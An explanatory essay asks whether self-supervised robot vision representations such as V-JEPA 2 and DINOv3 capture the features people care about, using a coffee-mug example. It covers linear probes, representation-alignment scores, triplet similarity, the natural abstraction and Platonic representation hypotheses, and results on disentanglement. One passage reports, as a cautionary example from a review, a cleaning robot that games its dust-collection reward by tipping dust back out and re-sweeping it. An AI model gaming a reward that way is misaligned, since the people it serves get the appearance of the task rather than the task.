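# Do self-supervised robot representations capture what people care about, and how can we test it?

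## What is a self-supervised representation?

A self-supervised representation is the list of numbers a neural network produces from an observation, such as an image or video, after learning to do so without human labels. The training target comes from the data itself, such as a hidden patch of a picture or the next frame of a video. Many robots now act on such representations, but the representations may not contain the distinctions people use to judge a robot's work.

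A robot arm carries a full mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop. The person at the table cares how far the mug tilts, how high it is above the table, and how close it gets to the laptop. The camera records brightness values rather than these quantities. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image has 196,608 such values, and most of them come from the table, wall and shadows.

The scene follows an example in *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), where the person's wishes also change from day to day. If the arm holds a favourite mug, it should stay low so that a slip does no damage. If steam interferes with the robot's sensors, the arm should keep well clear of the table. A full mug should stay far from the laptop, but a mug with only a shot of espresso can stay close to it, leaving the rest of the table free. These wishes conflict, but they all concern the same few things. In the paper's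 arm simulation, one movement took 2,037 numbers to write down, and the simulated person judged it by four: distance to the table, uprightness, horizontal distance to the laptop and distance to the human. A human-relevant feature is an aspect like these that changes how people judge a scene or a behaviour.

### Encoder, policy, reward and probe

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an observation into a representation, which researchers also call an embedding or a latent. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model from Meta, also called V-JEPA 2, whose encoder has about a billion parameters. In the robot version, the encoder turns each 256-by-256 frame into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers at each position. That makes 360,448 numbers, more than the frame itself contains. An encoder is therefore useful for how it arranges information, and it need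 not shrink the input. A good representation lets a simple formula recover the tilt of the mug, which the pixels hold only as a pattern across thousands of brightness values.

A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses actions. It takes the representation, often together with an instruction, and puts out motor commands, which for a typical arm means seven numbers per step: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A reward is a number that says how good a state or behaviour is, and a robot can train on it. For the mug one might write

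$$r = -a \cdot \text{tilt} \; - \; b \cdot \text{height above table} \; + \; c \cdot \text{distance from laptop}.$$

The weight *b* is positive on the day of the favourite mug and negative on the day of the steam. A new preference changes the weights but not the features, so a robot that has the right features can learn it from little data.

The policy and the reward both depend on the representation. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 100 papers, points out that this creates a mismatch, because people demonstrate or evaluate a task based on what they perceive, while the robot interprets the lesson using the numbers in its own representation. If the encoder has discarded tilt and stays fixed, no choice of *a* will recover it.

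Researchers often use a linear probe to test whether the representation encodes tilt. They freeze the encoder, collect images for which they know the true tilt, and fit the formula tilt ≈ *w·z* + *b*, where *z* is the representation and only *w* and *b* can change. Then they test the formula on new images. Because the formula is so simple, a good fit means that the encoder had already computed most of what is needed to predict tilt. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), the successor to V-JEPA 2, used a linear probe to predict the depth of indoor scenes from the representation, with a typical error of about 0.31 metres. The probe needs labels, but they are used only after the encoder is trained and don't change it. A successful probe shows that a feature is encoded, but not that the representation weights it as people do or that the robot uses it when it acts.

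### What the network trains on

Without labels, researchers have to design a training task whose correct answers can be derived from the data itself. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) calls the careful design of such tasks the "art and challenge" of the field. Six families of tasks matter for robots, and they require quite different things of an encoder processing an image of the mug.

Reconstruction hides parts of an image or video and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. VideoMAE, a widely used video encoder, was trained this way. Each pixel adds to the error, so a broad stretch of tabletop can outweigh the thin ellipse of coffee at the rim, where a dangerous tilt would show. In *VJEPA*, Huang (2026) criticizes generative models more generally for having to model unpredictable detail that later tasks never need.

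Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of one image, by cropping or recolouring it, and trains an encoder to give them similar representations while giving different images dissimilar ones. DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta with seven billion parameters, comes from the wider family of methods that learn by comparing images. In these methods, the alterations determine what counts as "the same". If the designers include rotated copies, they train the encoder to ignore rotation, and its representation may then lose the tilt of the mug. In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues object that this kind of similarity is purely visual and follows rules that designers wrote by hand.

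A third approach predicts representations instead of pixels. Its name is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and V-JEPA 2 is the best-known version for video. The network sees a clip *x* with blocks cut out and tries to predict how the encoder would represent the missing parts of the full clip *y*:

$$\min \; \lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}(y)) \rVert_1$$

*E* is the encoder, *P* the predictor, and Δ marks which blocks are missing. The model could make every prediction correct by giving every clip the same representation. To prevent this collapse, the target comes from *Ē*, a slowly updated average of the encoder's past versions, and "sg" (stop-gradient) keeps the training step from adjusting the target to suit the prediction. Assran and colleagues argue that the method favours predictable features, such as the path of a moving object, over unpredictable details,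 such as the position of each blade of grass. By that reasoning, the representation should keep the arc of the mug but not the curl of its steam. Coffee slopping towards the rim is less predictable than the mug's path but more predictable than the steam.

Frame order is an older training signal. In 2016, Misra, Zitnick and Hebert trained a network to verify whether video frames were in the right order, and *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) still cites their work. The task should make an encoder sensitive to events that run only one way, such as coffee spilling from a mug. But carrying the mug carefully from left to right looks natural in reverse, so the task does much less to make the encoder register how the arm carried it.

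Inverse dynamics trains a network to predict which action the robot took between two successive frames from the representations of those frames. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, write the training term as the squared error between the true action $a_t$ and the prediction $g(f(o_t), f(o_{t+1}))$, where *f* is the encoder, *o* is the camera image and *g* predicts the action. Wrist rotation is part of the action, so this term directly encourages the encoder to represent how the gripper turns. It hardly encourages the encoder to represent the laptop, which sits still and so doesn't help predict the action.

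Most video comes with no record of actions. Latent-action models infer a substitute. The network compresses the change from one frame to the next into a small code, then has to produce the second frame from the first frame and the code. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models, cites Genie, which inferred such codes from internet video and generated playable two-dimensional game worlds. In the kitchen, one code might stand for "the arm moves right". But a screen lighting up or a person walking through the background also changes the picture, and these changes compete with the arm's movement for space in the code.

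### Where robots use these representations in 2026

The simplest way to use a self-supervised representation is as a frozen vision system. *V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder fixed and trains two new parts on top of it, one that predicts future representations and one that generates actions. The system has 0.9 billion parameters, of which 0.6 billion are trainable. It succeeded in 97.25% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and in 79.25% on LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered conditions. When Zhang and colleagues substituted other encoders and kept the training budget the same, V-JEPA did best, and its lead grew as test conditions differed more from training. This is good evidence that the representation helps a robot finish tasks, but it doesn't show whether people would like how the robot does them.

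Self-supervised encoders also serve as the basis of world models, networks that predict how the representation of the scene will change after an action. Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. To give the system a task, the user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system encodes the photograph as $z_g$ and searches for the actions whose predicted outcome lies nearest to it:

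$$\text{cost}(a_1, \dots, a_T) = \lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where *s* is the current position of the arm and *z* the current representation. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. With this method, arms in two laboratories that the training data had never shown could pick up objects and put them down, without any reward.

Here, distance in the representation replaces the reward. The formula compares only the end of the imagined movement with the photograph, so moving the mug over the laptop scores as well as moving it around. If tilt has little effect on the distance, a mug that arrives half tipped over also gets a nearly perfect score. The user can add photographs of intermediate stages, as Assran and colleagues did for picking and placing, but then a person has supplied part of the judgement missing from the formula.

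Finally, vision-language-action models (VLAs) build a robot policy on a pretrained image-and-text model and map camera images and an instruction to actions. A recent example is *π0.7* (2026), from the US start-up Physical Intelligence. It combines Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma3 with an 860-million-parameter "action expert" that generates the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

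VLAs are a mixed case because human input enters at every stage of their training. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model from the same company, which starts from a model already trained on images and text from the web. Its further training includes captions, questions and answers about images, the locations of named objects, robot demonstrations and step-by-step spoken guidance from supervisors. Someone who captions a photograph "coffee spilled on a laptop" has picked out something people care about. So if a VLA registers tilt, it may have learned to do so from the captions, and the result would tell us little about what a model can learn from unlabelled video. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) shows how to separate the influence of language more clearly. It builds the same kind of policy once on a vision-language model and once on DINOv2, an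 image encoder with no language input. In the DINOv2 version, the instruction reaches only the part that generates actions.

### How far "without human labels" goes

People shape the data that even a purely self-supervised encoder learns from. The robot videos used to train the V-JEPA 2 planner are "unlabeled" in the sense that Assran and colleagues ignored any record of reward, task type or success, but a human operator steered the arm in every video. The encoder had earlier trained on more than a million hours of internet video, with almost a third of the sampling weight on YouTube tutorials, which show people how to do things properly. The team also filtered its largest source of video to keep scenes that resembled existing collections of human activity, and a model trained on the filtered videos scored 1.4 points higher on average in tests of visual understanding. DINOv3's training images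 likewise include some of ImageNet, a hand-labelled collection, though without the labels.

Designers also influence the representation, since they choose the training task. Bobu and colleagues, in their 2024 review, describe this as a trade in which engineers design the training task by hand instead of the features. "Self-supervised" therefore means only that no human judgement serves as the training target. People can still have a great deal of influence over what the network sees and what it has to predict.

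That influence might be enough for an encoder to register a mug's tilt without anyone having asked for it, because tilt affects how coffee moves and videos made by people contain far more level mugs than tipped ones. But none of the six training signals contains a term for what people value, so nothing in the training objective marks a level mug as better than one about to spill. Bobu and colleagues write that such representations "do not necessarily correspond to human features". People usually can't query the model for the answer either. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 papers presenting a world model offered a way to query the state of objects or their physical properties while the model runs. People therefore have to test whether a self-supervised representation captures the mug's tilt, its height and its distance from the laptop.

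## What would it mean for a robot's representation to match a person's?

Bobu and colleagues' 2024 review compares how a robot and a person represent the same state of the world. It does this because nobody can write out a person's idea of the mug as a list of numbers to check item by item against the robot's. For a state *s*, such as a full mug leaning over the laptop, the robot receives an observation $o_R$ from its sensors and the person receives $o_H$ through eyes and ears. The robot's encoder turns its observation into $\phi_R(o_R)$. The review assumes that the person similarly forms $\phi_H(o_H)$, a summary that keeps what matters for the task and leaves out most of the scene.

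### Four requirements

Bobu and colleagues want a robot's representation to capture everything relevant to the task. To show what can go wrong otherwise, they describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded for collecting dust. The robot tips the dust back onto the floor and sweeps it up again, because its representation includes the dust it collects but not the dust it adds to the floor.

The representation should also leave out irrelevant features. Otherwise, a policy can learn to rely on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what people care about. For example, if the level mugs in the training videos are mostly in bright light, the robot may learn to prefer bright light.

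The remaining requirements are that the people who work with the robot can teach it what they care about with little time and effort, and that they can understand what it has learned.

### A score for recoverability

The review combines these requirements into one score, which is higher when the robot's representation matches the person's better:

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \rVert_2^2 \; - \; \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

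*F* is a table of weights that turns the robot's numbers into a guess at the person's. The first term is the squared difference between that guess and the person's actual numbers, summed over all states. The "min" means that the score uses the table that makes this error smallest. If the error is still large, the representation lacks something the person cares about.

The second term addresses irrelevant content by adding a penalty of λ for each number in the representation. The designer picks the constant λ.

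The translation *F* has to be linear, which makes the first term a linear probe for all the person's features at once. If *F* could be any function, the raw camera image would get a recovery error near zero, because a large neural network could compute the mug's tilt from the pixels. Fitting such a network would also take many labels from the person, which violates the requirement that teaching be easy. Bobu and colleagues use linearity as a stand-in for "simple", following earlier experimental work.

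Explainability has no term of its own because, according to the review, it should follow from easy recovery. Once the robot has a good *F*, it can show the person pictures labelled with its estimates, such as "tilted, close to laptop", and the person can see which estimates are wrong.

### Two encoders and four mugs

Suppose the person cares about the mug's tilt and its nearness to the laptop, and cares twice as much about tilt. Four snapshots then have the following values, where tilt is −2 for an upright mug and 2 for a tipped one, and nearness is −1 for far and 1 for near.

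| Snapshot | Person (tilt, nearness) | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, far | (−2, −1) | −1 | (−2, 0, 2, 1) |
| Upright, near | (−2, 1) | 1 | (0, −2, −2, 1) |
| Tipped, far | (2, −1) | −1 | (0, 2, −2, 1) |
| Tipped, near | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 0, 2, 1) |

Encoder A keeps nearness and drops tilt. Encoder B outputs four numbers. The first two mix tilt and nearness, the third is the brightness of a lamp, and the fourth is the colour of the tablecloth, which never changes.

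*F* recovers nearness perfectly from A's single number, but it can't recover tilt, because each value of A goes with one upright mug and one tipped mug. Its best estimate of tilt is always 0, which is off by 2 in all four snapshots, so the error is 4 × 2² = 16 and the score is −16 − λ.

In B, the tilt is the sum of the first two numbers rather than any single number: −2 + 0 = −2 for the first snapshot and 0 + 2 = 2 for the third. Nearness is half the first number minus half the second. *F* puts zero weight on the lamp and the tablecloth, the error is 0, and the score is −4λ. Bobu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 when they re-scored earlier experiments. With that value, B scores −0.0004 and A scores −16.0001. A would score higher than B only if λ were above about 5.3.

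The example also shows how the choice of states can mislead. If we remove the second and third snapshots, the only tipped mug is also the only one near the laptop. *F* can then "recover" tilt from A by doubling A's number, and A's error falls to zero even though the encoder still does not measure tilt. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) warns of this problem in natural images and videos, where features often occur together and two systems that rely on different features can look alike.

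B's perfect result may also be misleading, because with four snapshots and four independent numbers, a linear map can reproduce any four values, including whether a radio was on in the next room. The definition avoids this problem by summing over all possible states, but anyone who measures the score on a sample has to fit *F* on some states and compute the error on others.

### Matching by similarity

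The second definition does without a translation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, describe a representation by its answers to questions of the form "is item *i* closer to item *j* than to item *k*?" For a network, distances between representations supply the answers. For a person, they can come from triplet queries, in which the person sees three items and picks the two most alike. Alignment is the share of questions on which the two agree:

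$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of differing answers}}{n(n-1)(n-2)/2}$$

The denominator is the number of distinct questions about *n* items. Four snapshots give 12 questions and a hundred give 485,100, so in practice a person answers only a sample. The definition can compare representations that differ in size or axes, which is its advantage. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots by comparing whole videos of a task instead of single images. The paper's method, RAPL, trains the encoder on such comparisons.

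An encoder can do perfectly on the first definition and badly on this one. Encoder C keeps exactly the two features the person cares about but squeezes the tilt axis, so an upright mug is −0.5 and a tipped one is 0.5, while nearness still runs from −1 to 1. A linear map multiplies C's tilt by four and recovers the person's numbers without error. Since C is penalized only for its two numbers, it scores −2λ, better than B. But the squeezed tilt axis distorts the distances between snapshots, so they don't match the person's.

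| Difference between two snapshots | Distance for the person | Distance in encoder C |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness only | 2 | 2 |
| Tilt only | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 4.47 | 2.24 |

To the person, an upright mug near the laptop is more like an upright mug far from it than like a tipped mug near it. Encoder C reverses this order. There are three questions for each of the four snapshots, and C gets one of the three wrong, so it agrees with the person on 8 out of 12, or 67%. This score overstates the match, because the eight correct answers all compare a snapshot that differs in one feature with a snapshot that differs in both, and any encoder that keeps the two features on separate axes gets those right. C is wrong on all four questions that compare a change in tilt with a change in nearness.

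C's 67% agreement also overstates how well it matches the person, because half of all answers would agree by chance. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat each answer as a message sent through a noisy channel. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of answers are flipped, each answer carries $1 - H(\epsilon)$ bits, where *H* is the entropy of a biased coin. If a third of answers were flipped at random, each would carry only 0.08 bits, and a person would need to give about twelve times as many answers to teach the system where a new item belongs. C's errors aren't random, so this figure is only a guide to how little 67% agreement can mean.

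Encoder B does even worse, getting eight of the twelve questions wrong and tying on the other four. Its lamp reading varies so much that two snapshots with the same lighting are always closest together, even if they differ in both tilt and nearness. Yet a linear map can recover everything the person cares about from B.

### Encoded, weighted and used

The two definitions test different properties. A feature is encoded if a simple readout can recover it from the representation. It is weighted if it affects distances in the representation about as much as it affects people's judgements. Tilt is encoded in both B and C, but it has too little weight in C, and in B the lamp's effect on distances masks tilt's.

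Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a starker version of the same split. In one system, 99% of the neurons encode signal A and 1% encode signal B, and in a second system the proportions are reversed. Regression makes the two look identical, because each signal can be recovered from either system, but comparing their tables of pairwise distances makes them look very dissimilar.

A feature can also be encoded and weighted without affecting what the robot does. For example, the policy may multiply the tilt by zero. A feature is used if changing it inside the representation changes the robot's actions. Neither definition covers this, because both concern only the encoder. Testing whether the tilt is used requires changing it in the representation, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the arm moves differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues make the general point that matching representations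 neither guarantee matching behaviour nor are necessary for it. Two sorting algorithms, for instance, can work in entirely different ways and return the same sorted list. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution against using distances in the representation to judge a signal's importance, because a system can rely on two signals equally while one of them changes the representation much less.

Which property matters most depends on how the robot uses its encoder. If engineers train a new reward or policy on top of a frozen representation, training can stretch the squeezed tilt axis back out, so encoding tilt at all may be enough. The V-JEPA 2 planner has no such training step. It chooses actions by how close their predicted outcomes are to a photograph of the goal, as measured in the representation, so the weights directly affect behaviour. Suppose the goal is an upright mug far from the laptop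 and the planner uses encoder C. A plan that ends with the mug in the right place but tipped is at distance 1 from the goal, and a plan that ends with it upright but near the laptop is at distance 2, so the planner tips the mug. By the person's own distances, the tipped mug is twice as far from the goal as the upright mug near the laptop.

### Problems with both definitions

Both definitions compare the robot's representation with $\phi_H$, which no one can observe. When Bobu and colleagues re-scored earlier experiments, they used a list of one to four features written down by researchers as the "human" representation, so the scores measured agreement with that list. If the list omits the steam that disturbs the robot's sensors, registering steam doesn't improve an encoder's score and adds a penalty of λ for the extra number.

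Triplets get closer to real judgements, but they don't remove the problem. Tian and colleagues say that the person's representation is unavailable and the full set of triplets is infinite, so they approximate these with a sample of triplets and, in their main experiments, a simulated person whose reward they know. They also rank the videos in each triplet by preference rather than by resemblance. Two equally bad videos, one with spilled coffee and one with a scratched table, would then count as alike, though most people would say they show quite different mistakes.

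Bobu and Peng (2022) note in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that people are imprecise when they have to put numbers on features. They add that when a representation fails to explain a person's answer, it can be hard to tell whether the representation lacks a feature or the person made a mistake. A very flexible representation makes this harder because it can fit almost any single answer.

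The count of dimensions is a crude measure of irrelevance. It adds one λ to B's score for the lamp whether the reading swings by 2 or by 200, although the larger swing would dominate every distance. It also scales badly to current encoders. V-JEPA 2 produces 360,448 numbers per frame, so its penalty would be about 36 points at λ = 0.0001. Even if it recovered tilt and nearness perfectly, it would lose on our four snapshots to encoder A, which can't tell a tipped mug from an upright one. If every snapshot occurred ten times, A's error would rise to 160 and V-JEPA 2 would win, with no change to either encoder. Bobu and colleagues suggest looking to the compression literature, such as information-bottleneck methods, for better ways to express "minimal".

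Some mistakes don't change the number of dimensions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes missing features, irrelevant features, and features at the wrong level of abstraction. If a robot tracks distance to the laptop when the person cares about distance to electronics in general, it has the right number of features. The error shows up only if the test states include a phone or a tablet.

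The features that matter also vary between people and tasks. For several people, Bobu and colleagues suggest matching the union of everyone's features, matching each person separately, or starting from the union and then specialising. The union includes features that a given person doesn't care about, which conflicts somewhat with the requirement to leave out irrelevant features.

Weights are even less stable, because they change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) describes a long debate in psychology about whether distances can represent human similarity judgements. Tversky objected in 1977 that these judgements depend on context and are asymmetric. A person may find A more similar to B than B to A, which no ordinary distance can reproduce. Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can fit the judgements very well if each context has its own weights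 for the dimensions. In the mug example, no fixed set of distances can be right both for the favourite mug, when height matters most, and for the full one, when the laptop does. "Weighted" therefore always means weighted for a particular person and task, whereas an encoder can encode the features for all people and tasks at once.

### What robotics researchers have measured

Muttenthaler and colleagues sort research on matching representations in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning by its aim: measuring how well two systems match, bridging them by finding a shared space, or increasing the match by changing one of them. Triplet agreement only measures the match. The score from the robotics review also measures it, but must first fit *F* as a bridge, and it runs only from robot to person. If the robot's representation contains more information than the person's, it loses points only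 through the dimension penalty. RAPL is a method for increasing the match.

Bobu and colleagues used their score mainly as a yardstick for comparing the kinds of representation that robots learn.

| Representation | Recovering what the person cares about | Size | Can people interpret it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Everything is there but hard to extract | Very large | No |
| List of features | Easy if the list is complete, hard if not | Grows with each feature | Yes |
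| Self-supervised embedding | Easy if training separated the right factors, which it may not have | Small by design | Perhaps, by its designer |
| Embedding trained with human feedback | More likely to contain the right information | Small by design | Perhaps, by its designer |
| Graph of objects and relations | Easy if complete, hard if not | Grows quickly with connections | Yes |

More structure generally brings a better match but requires more effort from people. The table is based mostly on reasoning about the methods, because the review found very few robotics papers that had measured a match. It discusses three, each of which shares at least one author with the review. None covers graphs, and their measures are similar but not identical to the review's score.

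In the first, from 2022, Tucker, Zhou and Shah found that an embedding trained partly on human task data aligned up to 60% better than raw observations. Bobu and co-workers reported in the same year that features a person taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, though the advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. Only the third, *SIRL*, includes a self-supervised embedding, which did no better than raw observations in the arm simulation. That embedding came from a small network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, so the result is weak evidence about V-JEPA 2 or DINOv3. The review's entry "small by design" doesn't fit V-JEPA 2 either.

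The shortage of measurements seems to have persisted into late 2026, although the phrase "representation alignment" has become common in robotics, often with a different meaning. In work on vision-language-action models, it usually means training a robot policy so that its internal features resemble those of a frozen vision encoder, the "teacher". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, compared 14 teachers to find what predicts which ones help. Policies tended to succeed more under altered conditions when states close together in the teacher's representation were followed by similar expert actions (a correlation of 0.87). How well a linear probe could recognise objects from the teacher's features did not predict success. Like the triplet definition, the better predictor depends on which states are neighbours,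 but it uses the expert's movements instead of a person's judgement. Two scenes that call for the same movement therefore count as alike even if a person would find one of them much more worrying.

Other recent measures also leave out that judgement. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compares neighbours in a model's image and text features with neighbours among the robot's trajectories. *HARP-VLA* (2026) measures how close a video of a human is to the paired video of a robot, which shows whether the representation carries over from one body to another. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) does compare models with people, but it uses people's brain activity during video games, and the models are software agents rather than robots.

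*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* comes closest to the original question. In it, people correct the robot's list of features in ordinary language, for instance by telling it not to spill coffee on the laptop. The main measure is still how much reward the robot earns under a "true" reward function that the researchers defined in advance. A high reward shows that the corrected features were good enough for that task, but a robot could earn it with a representation that ignores something the person cares about if the researchers also left that out of the reward function.

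## Why expect human distinctions to emerge without human labels?

A network can learn from unlabelled video that coffee runs downhill and that a mug's tilt affects where it goes. Two hypotheses extend this idea to human distinctions in general and predict that capable learners will arrive at many of them on their own. However, theorems about learning from unlabelled data show that observations alone don't determine which distinctions a learner ends up with.

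### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that the physical world makes learners likely to form certain concepts. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides this idea into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that matters far away. When balls bounce in a closed box, for example, chaos soon wipes out the details of their starting positions, and only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction. The second claim is that such summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that many kinds of learner settle on roughly the same concepts.

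In the kitchen, how much coffee left the mug and where it landed affect the laptop an hour later, but the exact motion of the coffee's molecules does not. The amount and location both depend on the mug's tilt, so the hypothesis predicts that a robot and a person who watch the same kitchen will both learn to use something like tilt. Wentworth proposed testing such predictions by simulating a system in detail, computing which information persists at a distance, and looking for that information in networks trained on the simulation.

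Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another's. Suppose a person and a robot make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as pictures of the mug from two cameras. A latent variable Λ is a quantity that a model infers without observing it directly. It is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

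The left-hand condition, mediation, means that Λ explains everything the two observations have in common. The right-hand condition, redundancy, means that we can work out Λ from either observation alone. Temperature meets both conditions for two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, examining the molecules in one portion gives us no further information about those in the other.

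If the person's concept is natural and the robot's latent explains everything the two pictures share, then the latent determines the concept. This argument relies mainly on redundancy, meaning that information about the concept appears in both pictures. All the information the pictures share passes through the robot's latent, so information about the concept must too. For example, both cameras can see the mug's tilt, so a latent that fully accounts for the match between the pictures must encode the tilt. It need not encode a crack that only one camera can see.

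This guarantees less about a trained robot than it seems to. Real networks account for only part of what two pictures share, although the theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that some sets of observations have no natural latent. "Determines" allows any function, however complicated, so the tilt could be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. The theorem also doesn't cover how much weight the tilt gets.

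### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar expectation by comparing trained networks. It proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and it gives three reasons. Few representations can serve many tasks at once, so each added task narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which makes large ones less likely to do the same job in needlessly different ways.

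Huh and colleagues derive convergence mathematically for an idealized world. In it, a contrastive learner trains to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Its best representation *f* satisfies

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + \text{constant},$$

so two observations are similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance. If every sensor records the world without losing information, these frequencies are the same for images, text and touch, and all such learners arrive at the same similarities. Tipped mugs would end up near puddles, because the two often appear together, whether or not anyone minds the puddle.

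Real sensors lose information. An ordinary camera, for instance, doesn't measure the temperature of a pan. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information, and in 2024 they said robotics still lacked a standard way to represent the state of the world.

### What the tests found

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they also measured the overlap between the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap rose with the quality of the language model but reached only 0.16 out of 1.

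Researchers disagree about what the rise in similarity means. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and found that it grows with network size. They then corrected the scores of 204 pairs of models for this. The scores' correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities between samples at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

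*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also found convergence on a larger scale. It compared models by their minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the samples. The trees overlapped more as the models became more capable, but this trend flattened when the linked samples also had to be equally far apart in both models.

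In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they increased the number of samples from 1,024 to 15 million. With so many candidates, the nearest image to a picture of a car might show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption might describe the same model of car in any pose. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Vision models therefore seem to share fine distinctions with one another but not with language, which is the closest these tests come to a record of human distinctions.

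Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the dispute to the choice of measure. About 88% of the tree links that two models share join a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the tree result mostly repeats the neighbour result. Part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues saw comes from looking at ever shorter distances while keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Correcting the best score over all pairs of layers for chance, as Gröger and colleagues did, can also make a trend disappear. Shi and colleagues therefore regard convergence on overall geometry as an open question.

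This matters for the mug because upright and tipping mugs belong to the same category. Two models could group objects into the same categories and still arrange mugs quite differently. The V-JEPA 2 planner chooses actions by distance, which is the property with the weakest evidence for convergence.

One test used world models of the kind robots use for planning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained the same six-layer predictor on different frozen image encoders, in five simulated environments such as mazes and rope handling. With three families of transformer encoders, the predictors' internal states had increasingly similar neighbours as training went on. In several cases, a small trained adapter could connect one predictor to another with little loss in planning success. The predictor trained on ResNet, an older convolutional encoder,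 remained dissimilar to the others. It also planned badly, succeeding in 26% of trials on a block-pushing task, against 90% for the best model. However, Li and colleagues found that similarity and planning skill were partly independent.

ResNet's failure to converge suggests that some of the agreement comes from architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a more extreme example from language models, in which untrained networks scored 0.864 on one similarity measure and trained ones scored 0.612. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) builds on the Platonic hypothesis but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Most of these tests compare networks only with other networks. Huh and colleagues did find that statistics from images and from text both arrange colours much as human perception does, but judging how similar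 two colours are is very different from judging whether a tilt is dangerous.

### The same data, different factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement for arbitrary data without labels or built-in assumptions. In a disentangled representation, each number follows one underlying factor, such as tilt or lighting. The proof is an argument against expecting human distinctions to emerge from unlabelled data alone.

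Two factors are enough to show why. Let $z_1$ be the mug's tilt and $z_2$ the brightness of a lamp, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose they are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

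$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Squaring and adding gives $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, and a rotation doesn't stretch areas, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ have exactly the same density and are also independent. If the camera turns the original factors into an image $g(z_1, z_2)$, we can write the same image in terms of the new ones:

$$h(u_1, u_2) = g\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

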